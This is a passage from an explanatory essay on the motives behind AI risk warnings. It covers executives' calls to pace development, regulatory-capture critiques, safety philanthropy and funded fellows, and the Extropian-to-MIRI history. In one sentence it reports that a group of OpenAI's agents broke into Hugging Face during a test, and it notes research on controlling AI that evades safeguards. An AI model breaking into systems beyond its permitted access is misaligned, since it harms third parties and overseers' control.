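Some facts fit the advertising theory. In January 2026 Quartz commented that Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* could be read as a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. His November essay argued for caution, but one passage had a more obvious commercial effect, persuading some investors that Claude could replace other companies' products. He wrote that Anthropic was improving its security by replacing outside software with its own programs where it could, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as the passage drew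 attention, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report.

But several of these leaders were worried before they had much to sell. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI risk to 2016, well before he founded Anthropic. Advertising can't explain why they first became worried, though it may affect how often they say so now.

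Employees have raised similar worries. In July 2026, 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" but that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

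### The calls to slow down

The companies' behaviour came under closer scrutiny after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had changed his mind about how fast to go because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because, during a test in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and he did not call for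 a halt.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis thought the essay pointed in the right direction, though details remained to be settled. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing, but The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he insisted a handful of companies must not control the technology.

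Critics noted that the plan required little of Anthropic alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company had committed on its own only to inspection, while any slowdown depended on rivals and governments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about an earlier promise, from June, which applied only if every competitor also slowed down and so would require nothing if one refused.

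In November Anthropic took steps that did not depend on others. Mynavi News reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

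Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or can confirm when training starts. New versions of its products came out on schedule in September and November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although an index was adding the stock at the same time. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. That disclosure partly helps the company, and Tech Trenches accepts that something really was delayed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

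The other safety measures have a mixed record. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. Opening companies to inspection has proved harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi, who wants much stronger action, praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in. But he found that neither was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. So the strong form of the advertising theory, in which companies never sacrifice anything because of their warnings, is wrong, but the sacrifices so far have been modest and outsiders mostly can't measure them.

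### Who would gain from the rules?

The case for regulatory capture is stronger on some points than others. Amodei asked the US government for a waiver from competition law so that rival companies could discuss joint limits on development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the result would be a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply with the new rules.

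Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, he writes, they will eventually apply for a job there. The bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent can do their work because governments require it. Without that requirement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

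Amodei's later proposals partly address this. In November he asked for laws requiring tests and audits by a government agency or an approved outside body, with power to block a model's release or even a company's internal use of it. He wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The rules would cover companies at or near the frontier of AI capability, so a small start-up would be exempt until it came close. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

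A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on the last two points, since a single weak federal law and a shield from lawsuits would benefit it greatly. The waiting period would probably also hold back the leading company most, because it has the best model to build on. Close challengers and makers of freely available models could still suffer, and Amodei may have expected Congress to weaken his proposals. But as written, the November plan fits the bootlegger theory poorly, and better fits the claim that he wants his competitors bound by limits he is willing to accept himself.

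Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sees a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 and argues that existing liability laws are enough, sells the chips that a faster race would require. Zuckerberg also says that competition and liability already give each company reason to act safely, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). The investor Michael Burry instead suspects the motives of those who support a slowdown. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he says that talk of danger could supply "hype & puffery" before companies sell shares, and that a slowdown would help the leading companies as competitors catch up.

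It is hard to tell who is sincere by looking at self-interest, because self-interest can explain almost any position. A leading company might want a slowdown to protect its lead, and a company that has fallen behind might want one to catch up. Musk's company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, yet he supported Amodei, as he had supported a six-month pause in 2023. Meta also trails them, but Zuckerberg rejected the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

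David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, proposed a simpler test. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI think their unreleased models are dangerous, they can agree not to build superintelligence. Amodei replies that authoritarian states might then build it first, and he thinks AI's benefits are worth having. Sacks's test would be more useful if outsiders could see how fast each company was moving. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining and how this had improved over time. According to Zvi, it proposed the measure as a way to track the pace of development and asked other companies to publish the same figures.

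## Philanthropy and the growth of the AI safety field

Company leaders can promise a good future in essays that take little more than time to write. Most people who warn about AI for a living work for nonprofits, universities and think tanks, and a few rich donors supply much of their pay. Those donors largely created the AI safety field, meaning the researchers, institutes and funders who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Their giving grew very fast in 2025 and 2026 and is the best evidence that the people who warn have more money behind them. The strength of that evidence depends on what the money buys.

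### From a few donors to a billion dollars

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* begins the field's history with MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under a different name. Its staff first wanted to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than people at any cognitive task, but in 2005 they turned to the dangers instead. A small group of private donors paid for this work. The main donor, the investor Peter Thiel, met the founders of DeepMind through Yudkowsky and became the first investor in their company, which was building AI.

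Larger sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute (FLI). The biggest donors since then have been Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. They provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Holden Karnofsky developed its AI risk programme from 2016, and by 2023 the programme had given $330 million. Campos and Schiff regard the resulting field as an elite-led project, closer to the nuclear safety community than to a mass movement.

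Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Field-building pays for things like courses, fellowships and seed grants that are meant to create a profession. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff think AI could transform society within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money. These totals are commitments that may be spent over several years, since one grant may last for three years.

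Manifund, a platform that passes donations to AI safety projects, keeps a list of the other large funders. The table gives the figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026, with the four smallest funders combined.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025: public grant lists of two of its funds |
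| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 2026: target from a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026: upper limit, covering other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Target from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly AI, with some other causes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
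| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Estimate and private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | AI safety grants only |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Partly estimates |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these sums count some money twice and leave some out. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. Coefficient's public lists also omit some large grants, including one of $160 million. Even for 2025, Coefficient's own total and Manifund's differ by $58 million because they define AI safety differently.

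The funders in the table are also not fully independent of one another. Moskovitz paid $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, paid the other $34 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons. Coefficient accounted for almost three quarters of the 2025 total.

Coefficient Giving itself sees this concentration as a weakness. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a policy group's credibility depends partly on who funds it. For example, a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. It also estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. Rapid growth in AI safety funding has since narrowed that gap. If the 2026 forecasts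 hold, climate giving at its 2023 level would be five to eight times as large as AI safety giving.

### Research, policy and communication

Only part of this money goes towards spreading visions of the future, and the biggest recent grants pay for research. Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of an AI that tries to evade its safeguards. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will get $10 million to start an institute that draws mathematicians into the field. These four grants total at least $308 million. Most of the people they support will write code, prove theorems or compile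 statistics, and few members of the public will see the results.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and governance, a number growing by about 30% a year. Longterm Wiki summarises the same analysis as finding about 600 technical staff, for a total of roughly 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. Non-technical work therefore employs almost as many people as technical research. Research probably receives more of the money because it needs expensive computing power and has to compete with AI companies' salaries.

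All these counts involve judgement. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field, describes people who hold leading positions at several organisations because they fund them. One group that trains young researchers devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI. Others fit the AI safety label but have little to do with extinction, such as a project that collects stories of "AI psychosis", mental illness linked to chatbot use. The contractor also found Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group founded by a former congressman, with 34 employees and a budget that is probably over $20 million a year.

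Recorded funding for public communication is much smaller. FLI's eight grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, of which $1 million went to the media company HITRECORD. FLI also planned to spend $100,000 a month on a programme for people who make online videos about AI safety, which over a year is about a third of 1% of what Coefficient committed in 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which has nine staff, announced a "six-figure" advertising campaign that year. These examples understate the total, because Coefficient's grants for training and field-building can also pay for media projects.

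One reason for the small share may be that the main donor's staff have doubted the value of publicity. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He gave export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes as examples. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work, though he noted that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people behind that progress.

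### How a grant turns into testimony and news

Grants can make a subject prominent without funding any advertising. In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood about $36.6 million. After the break-in at Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, to investigate its agents. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. Their report made news around the world, and TNW covered the grant in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

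Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended the arrangement, arguing that philanthropy can act faster than government and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The donors could not have known in November that the break-in would happen, but they had already paid for people who could study such an incident, so the public learned about it from specialists in AI risk as well as from the company.

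A similar sequence took place in Washington in 2023. In April, Coefficient gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Also in April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing developers of advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and other witnesses "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes these events. RAND told Politico that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

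The grant came before the testimony but may not have caused it. Effective altruists ask what would have happened without a donation, as Campos and Schiff explain. If ten other teams are working on the same question, funding an eleventh may change very little. Alstott had worked on technology in the Biden White House, so senators might have invited him anyway. More plausibly, grants of this size made such experts more numerous and easier to find.

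Grants for AI safety can also strengthen the companies they were meant to restrain. In 2017 Coefficient gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work. Some people in the field think this sped up the race to build powerful AI. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave people who worried about safety more of a say. OpenAI later made some of the best-known promises of a good future with AI.

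Moskovitz also took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and promised that any profit would go to philanthropy. Coefficient itself now invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it would give its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would have no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work it funds.

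AI safety funding could become more closely tied to the AI industry. Berger expects newly rich shareholders in AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes, assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If some of this money reaches the AI safety field, the field's budget would rise and fall with the value of the companies it examines. A fall in AI shares would then leave less money for outside scrutiny, regardless of whether the risk had changed.

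### Fellows, reporters and influencers

Critics object most to grants that place people inside institutions the public expects to be independent. The Politico investigation found that Coefficient, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Coefficient effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

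Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and scientific societies have long done so. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The computer scientist Deborah Raji expected a focus on future catastrophe to distract lawmakers from biased systems and privacy, and thought licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI.

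Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Yet a 2022 recruitment document said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes, though it said applicants did not need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot saw the fellows as a remedy for Congress's lack of technical staff, which leaves it dependent on company lobbyists. Nobody measured whether offices with a fellow wrote different bills from other offices. Access has not guaranteed results, since Amodei was still asking for mandatory tests and audits in November 2026.

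Funded journalism raises a similar problem. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and NBC News. Coefficient is its largest donor, and FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and that fellows who wrote about AI's benefits often wrote negative pieces too.

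Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says that the host newsrooms have complete editorial control. NBC also disclosed the connection when its fellow reported on complaints that OpenAI was using the courts to silence critics, including FLI. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, so its review cannot show that the money changed the coverage. Many of the fellows' stories were about deepfakes, cheating, energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm, which any reporter covering AI might write about. Funders also pay for journalism on more hopeful subjects. Coefficient gave $1 million to The Argument, a political magazine, for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The magazine later ran a favourable review of a book that accuses AI companies of risking humanity's destruction.

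Online video is the most recent channel, and the one that most obviously aims to persuade. For most of the past decade, donors had tried to convince elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Some now pay people who already have an audience. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen of them for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of the content they made during the fellowship concerned AI's effects on society. Those effects include job losses as well as extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work.

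Paying established creators can greatly increase an organisation's reach. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. But viewers may not adopt the sponsor's opinion. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

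Unpaid messages can reach at least as many people as sponsored ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, posted about his resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Coxon's former job gave his warning an authority that a sponsored video lacks. Donors had funded research and discussion of such estimates for years, so they probably deserve some credit or blame for the debate, but not for the attention his post brought to it.

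### Weiss-Blatt's map of the field

The most persistent critic of this funding is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's AI debate, she estimated that effective altruist organisations had given the "AI existential risk" field half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly through Coefficient. She added up grants listed on the funders' websites and in public databases such as OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List, leaving out money for more immediate problems such as privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The total is plausible, since Campos and Schiff put the figure for Coefficient alone at $330 million by 2023.

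Weiss-Blatt later mapped hundreds of groups and raised her estimate to more than $1 billion. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reports her conclusion that the movement was top-down and funded largely by a few men. They were Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks used her research to denounce a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he blamed for Americans' distrust of AI.

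Such a total depends on when the researcher counts the money. Weiss-Blatt's website lists an article about a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to FLI. Her first estimate for the entire field was smaller than that, so it must have left the donation out. FLI made grants of about $7 million in 2025, so a researcher who counted the donation when it arrived would be counting many years of spending at once.

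Coefficient replied that it isn't in the business of spreading doom. A spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human life, that much of the organisation's work supports scientific progress, and that AI has both enormous potential and unprecedented risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that the map contains university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. He also said that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about.

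Weiss-Blatt has strong evidence of where the money came from. People in the field are open about its size and publish their own guide, *Map of AI Safety v2*, which sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories. But a grant to a group doesn't show what the group said or whether anyone believed it. Grants also go to people who disagree with each other, such as those who want to halt AI development and those who want to work with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complains that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. A centrally directed campaign would probably have a more consistent message.

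### Who pays for hope

Some funders of warnings about AI also fund hopeful visions of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* opens by arguing that many narratives warn of dystopia but too few offer hopeful visions. In 2022 the institute held a worldbuilding contest, where entrants designed a believable good future in detail, and a competition for television pilots in which AI does good. It then made a podcast about a world in 2045 that has avoided major wars, the climate crisis and the potential harms of AI.

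FLI's list also includes two events with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology. One was a 2025 course in San Francisco that taught people to write scenarios for 2035 and work backwards from the future they wanted. Foresight also runs its own programme for hopeful visions, Existential Hope. Projects of this kind are much smaller than the largest research grants. FLI's 2025 grants for all purposes totalled about a tenth of what Coefficient promised Redwood.

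Hopeful visions of AI receive far more funding if the count includes money for bringing about a good future as well as money for describing one. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made curing diseases one of its main programmes. By September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its work. Anthropic has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. Schmidt Sciences, listed in the table as a safety funder, spends less of its AI budget on safety than on beneficial uses and making AI more capable. Campos and Schiff suggest that "AI for good", the use of AI on problems such as disease and deforestation, may be the most prominent form AI takes in philanthropy.

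The same distinction applies to warnings. A grant for better control of AI systems funds work to prevent a feared outcome without describing that outcome to anyone, just as a grant for an AI-designed drug funds work towards a hoped-for one. If only depictions count, both sides receive modest sums, with warnings probably ahead because of the videos and advertising. If practical work counts as well, the safety field's $566 million in 2025 is much smaller than the total that foundations and companies spend on useful AI.

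### Buying machines is not buying persuasion

People who think those warning about AI have little money compared with the companies building it often point to the companies' capital spending, which goes on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. That is nearly 1,200 times the $351 million that Coefficient committed to AI safety that year.

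The four companies' $410 billion in capital spending averages about $47 million an hour over the year. At that rate, they would have spent an amount equal to Coefficient's 2025 commitments in seven and a half hours, and Manifund's rough total for that year in about twelve. At the rate planned for 2026, they would spend the $1.85 billion expected from all the funders in a little over 22 hours. Philanthropy has therefore been growing faster than the companies' capital spending.

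But building data centres does not persuade anybody that the future will be good. Companies buy servers to run search engines, store files, show advertisements and rent computing power to other businesses, as well as to train AI. Most of this spending would make commercial sense even if no executive had ever published a utopian vision. The spending could make people more hopeful, if a doctor uses AI to catch their tumour, or less hopeful, if they blame a new data centre nearby for a higher electricity bill.

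Capital spending measures how much companies and their investors are willing to stake on AI. By that measure, the commercial forecast behind many utopian visions has a very large following. The spending doesn't show that these companies and investors expect life to become far better for nearly everyone. An investor can buy shares because he expects AI to replace millions of workers, and still think the result will be grim for those workers.

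A closer comparison would look at what it costs to spread each vision. Here the companies have an advantage that hardly appears in any budget, because when the head of a large AI company posts an essay, journalists report it at no charge. ControlAI had to pay to get beyond its 8,000 views. The warners' communication spending is so easy to find partly because they have to buy the kind of audience that the best-known utopians already have.

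## Organised utopians, from the Extropians to effective accelerationism

In the late 1980s, a few people began forming groups around a hopeful vision of advanced AI, and for more than ten years hardly anyone organised against them. The groups stayed small and had little money. Some members lost confidence that superintelligence would turn out well and went on to build much of the movement that now warns about it.

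### The Extropians

In 1988 two graduate students in Los Angeles published the first issue of a magazine called Extropy. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. One was Max More, an Englishman who had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving himself. The other wrote as T. O. Morrow. By "extropy" they meant the opposite of entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down.

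Extropians hoped to live for centuries, become more intelligent, settle space and eventually copy their minds into computers, which they called uploading. They were also libertarians, and More thought private owners would look after the oceans and the air better than governments did. AI was only one of their interests. More (1997) listed it in *Extropy Institute information* among the group's aims, alongside longer lives, better reasoning and moving off the planet. One regular came to the group through cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. A count of Extropians therefore overstates how many people had organised around AI.

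More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, when the community was growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*. An email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper The Observer, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list. The institute was an office upstairs at More's apartment, and More admitted it was just scraping by. At the 1997 fee for American members, $30 a year, 360 members would have paid about $11,000 a year.

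The mailing list was very influential for its size. A reference page on doc.surf lists its members as including Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Minsky gave the keynote at the institute's 1995 conference. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, a separate group for people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

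The Extropians remained a small club partly because their philosophy gave them little to do together. Romana Machado, a prominent member, published a five-step plan for fighting entropy that anyone could follow alone. She told readers to look after their minds, look after their bodies, plan their finances, learn self-defence and sign a cryonics contract.

Money was another problem. Max More recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that two graduate students had started the Extropy Institute with no money, which was "not the best way to start an organization". He added that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to groups that grew out of the movement. *Support our future*, the institute's appeal for donations, described "a growing swell of opposition and fear". The institute closed in 2006.

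### Kurzweil and the inevitable singularity

Ray Kurzweil reached far more people than the Extropians did. In his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would arrive around 2045. He regarded anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life as a "singularitarian". A reader could meet that definition without attending a meeting or giving money.

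Yudkowsky had already complained about this attitude in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), where he wrote that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the singularity, and that any talk of influencing it met with "blank incomprehension". He thought Kurzweil considered the argument won once an audience believed that the singularity would happen. Yudkowsky was a rival, however, and in the same exchange the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended Kurzweil, suggesting that he hoped to improve the outcome by helping people to understand it.

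Even so, the disagreement helps explain why so few utopians organised. People who are sure a good future is coming may enjoy reading about it but have no urgent reason to found an institute, while those who think the same technology is coming but could go wrong have work to do before it arrives. Amodei's argument about leverage, two decades later, is similar, but he relies on market forces, whereas Kurzweil relied on the general trend of technology.

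### How an institute for hastening superintelligence changed its mind

Yudkowsky grew up enthusiastic about technology. In his essay *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled his father saying that the present system, had it existed when cars were invented, would have outlawed them to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources.

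In January 2000 he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and two other mailing lists, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, whom he had met on an Extropian chat list. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed it would also be more moral than humans. If they were right, the machine would work out what was good and do it, so any delay would prolong needless suffering.

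Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was false, because a very intelligent system could be extremely good at reaching its goals and still have terrible ones. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He had also argued that a careful project should not slow down, because careless rivals would overtake it. He now thought that being the best of the available projects was no protection if that project still got it wrong, however clever its reasons.

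The change was more gradual than this account of a single realisation suggests. The institute's first official mission, in 2000, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 Yudkowsky published a long document on how to make an AI friendly. He had seen the problem before 2002, but he had not believed he could fail to solve it. He compared his earlier self to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt.

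Outsiders often date the institute's turn to 2005, while MIRI dates it to 2000–2003. The earlier dates are more convincing. Yudkowsky wrote his recollection six years after the event, but his complaint about Kurzweil shows that by June 2002 he thought people could and should influence the outcome.

His reversal mattered because he took an audience and an institution with him. He wrote a long series of blog posts about reasoning and AI that led to the online forum LessWrong, where people who worried about superintelligence could find one another. Meanwhile the institute ran a hopeful public event, the annual Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, with talks on robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. It then sold the summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, renamed itself MIRI, and kept its research on what could go wrong with AI.

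Enthusiasts became the core of the movement that warns about advanced AI because most people in 2000 thought of superintelligence as science fiction and so had no reason to fear it. The enthusiasts who became worried had a reason to organise, while many who stayed hopeful worked on other projects. Max More, for example, ran a cryonics company for a decade, and he credits Extropians with creating Bitcoin.

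Rich technologists also supported the worried group without taking it very seriously. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* compares them to a financier who patronises the arts, and suggests that their support reassured them that their industry had a thoughtful side. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a subculture that had been discussing the danger for about twenty years was ready to explain it to the public. In 2023 MIRI shifted much of its effort to reaching a broad audience. It demands a halt only until someone solves the alignment problem, and that condition is what remains of the original hope.

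### The argument that both camps share one ideology

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper that treats people hopeful about advanced AI and people worried about it as a single group. They coined the label TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a belief in humanity's destiny in space, and Rationalism here means the community that grew up around LessWrong.

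DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* tries to explain how AGI became such a dominant goal, with companies spending vast sums on it. Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, classism and ableism persist among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

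In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres places accelerationists and effective altruists about an inch apart on an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, with the field of AI ethics about three feet from both. Accelerationists and longtermists both hope for an enormous civilisation spread through space, fear technological stagnation and accept that machines might replace biological humans. Torres quotes William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, who wrote that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good". In Torres's view, the two camps agree about where humanity should go but disagree about how likely it is to be destroyed on the way.

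There is good evidence for a common history. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil were all on the same mailing list, and Julian Huxley, the biologist whose 1957 essay popularised the word "transhumanism", openly endorsed eugenics. But that history doesn't show what people believe now. Someone can think AI might kill everyone without wanting to become a machine or knowing who Huxley was.

Writers sympathetic to effective altruism similarly reply that Torres confuses the ideas people discuss with the ideas they hold, and assumes that anyone who accepts one belief in the bundle accepts the others. Torres concedes part of this, noting that many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI.

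A stronger reply is that the two sides disagree almost completely about the next ten years, even if they would like similar things to exist in a million years. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, puts the chance that AGI will cause an existential catastrophe at zero or close to it. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, enforced by military action if necessary. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that both philosophies conveniently justify getting rich. That charge fits an investor who opposes regulation much better than it fits MIRI, because a company cannot profit from AI that it is banned from building.

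If Gebru and Torres are even partly right about shared goals, some of the best-organised people who talk about catastrophe would count as utopians who expect to fail, which complicates the claim that utopianism has no following.

### The comparison with religion

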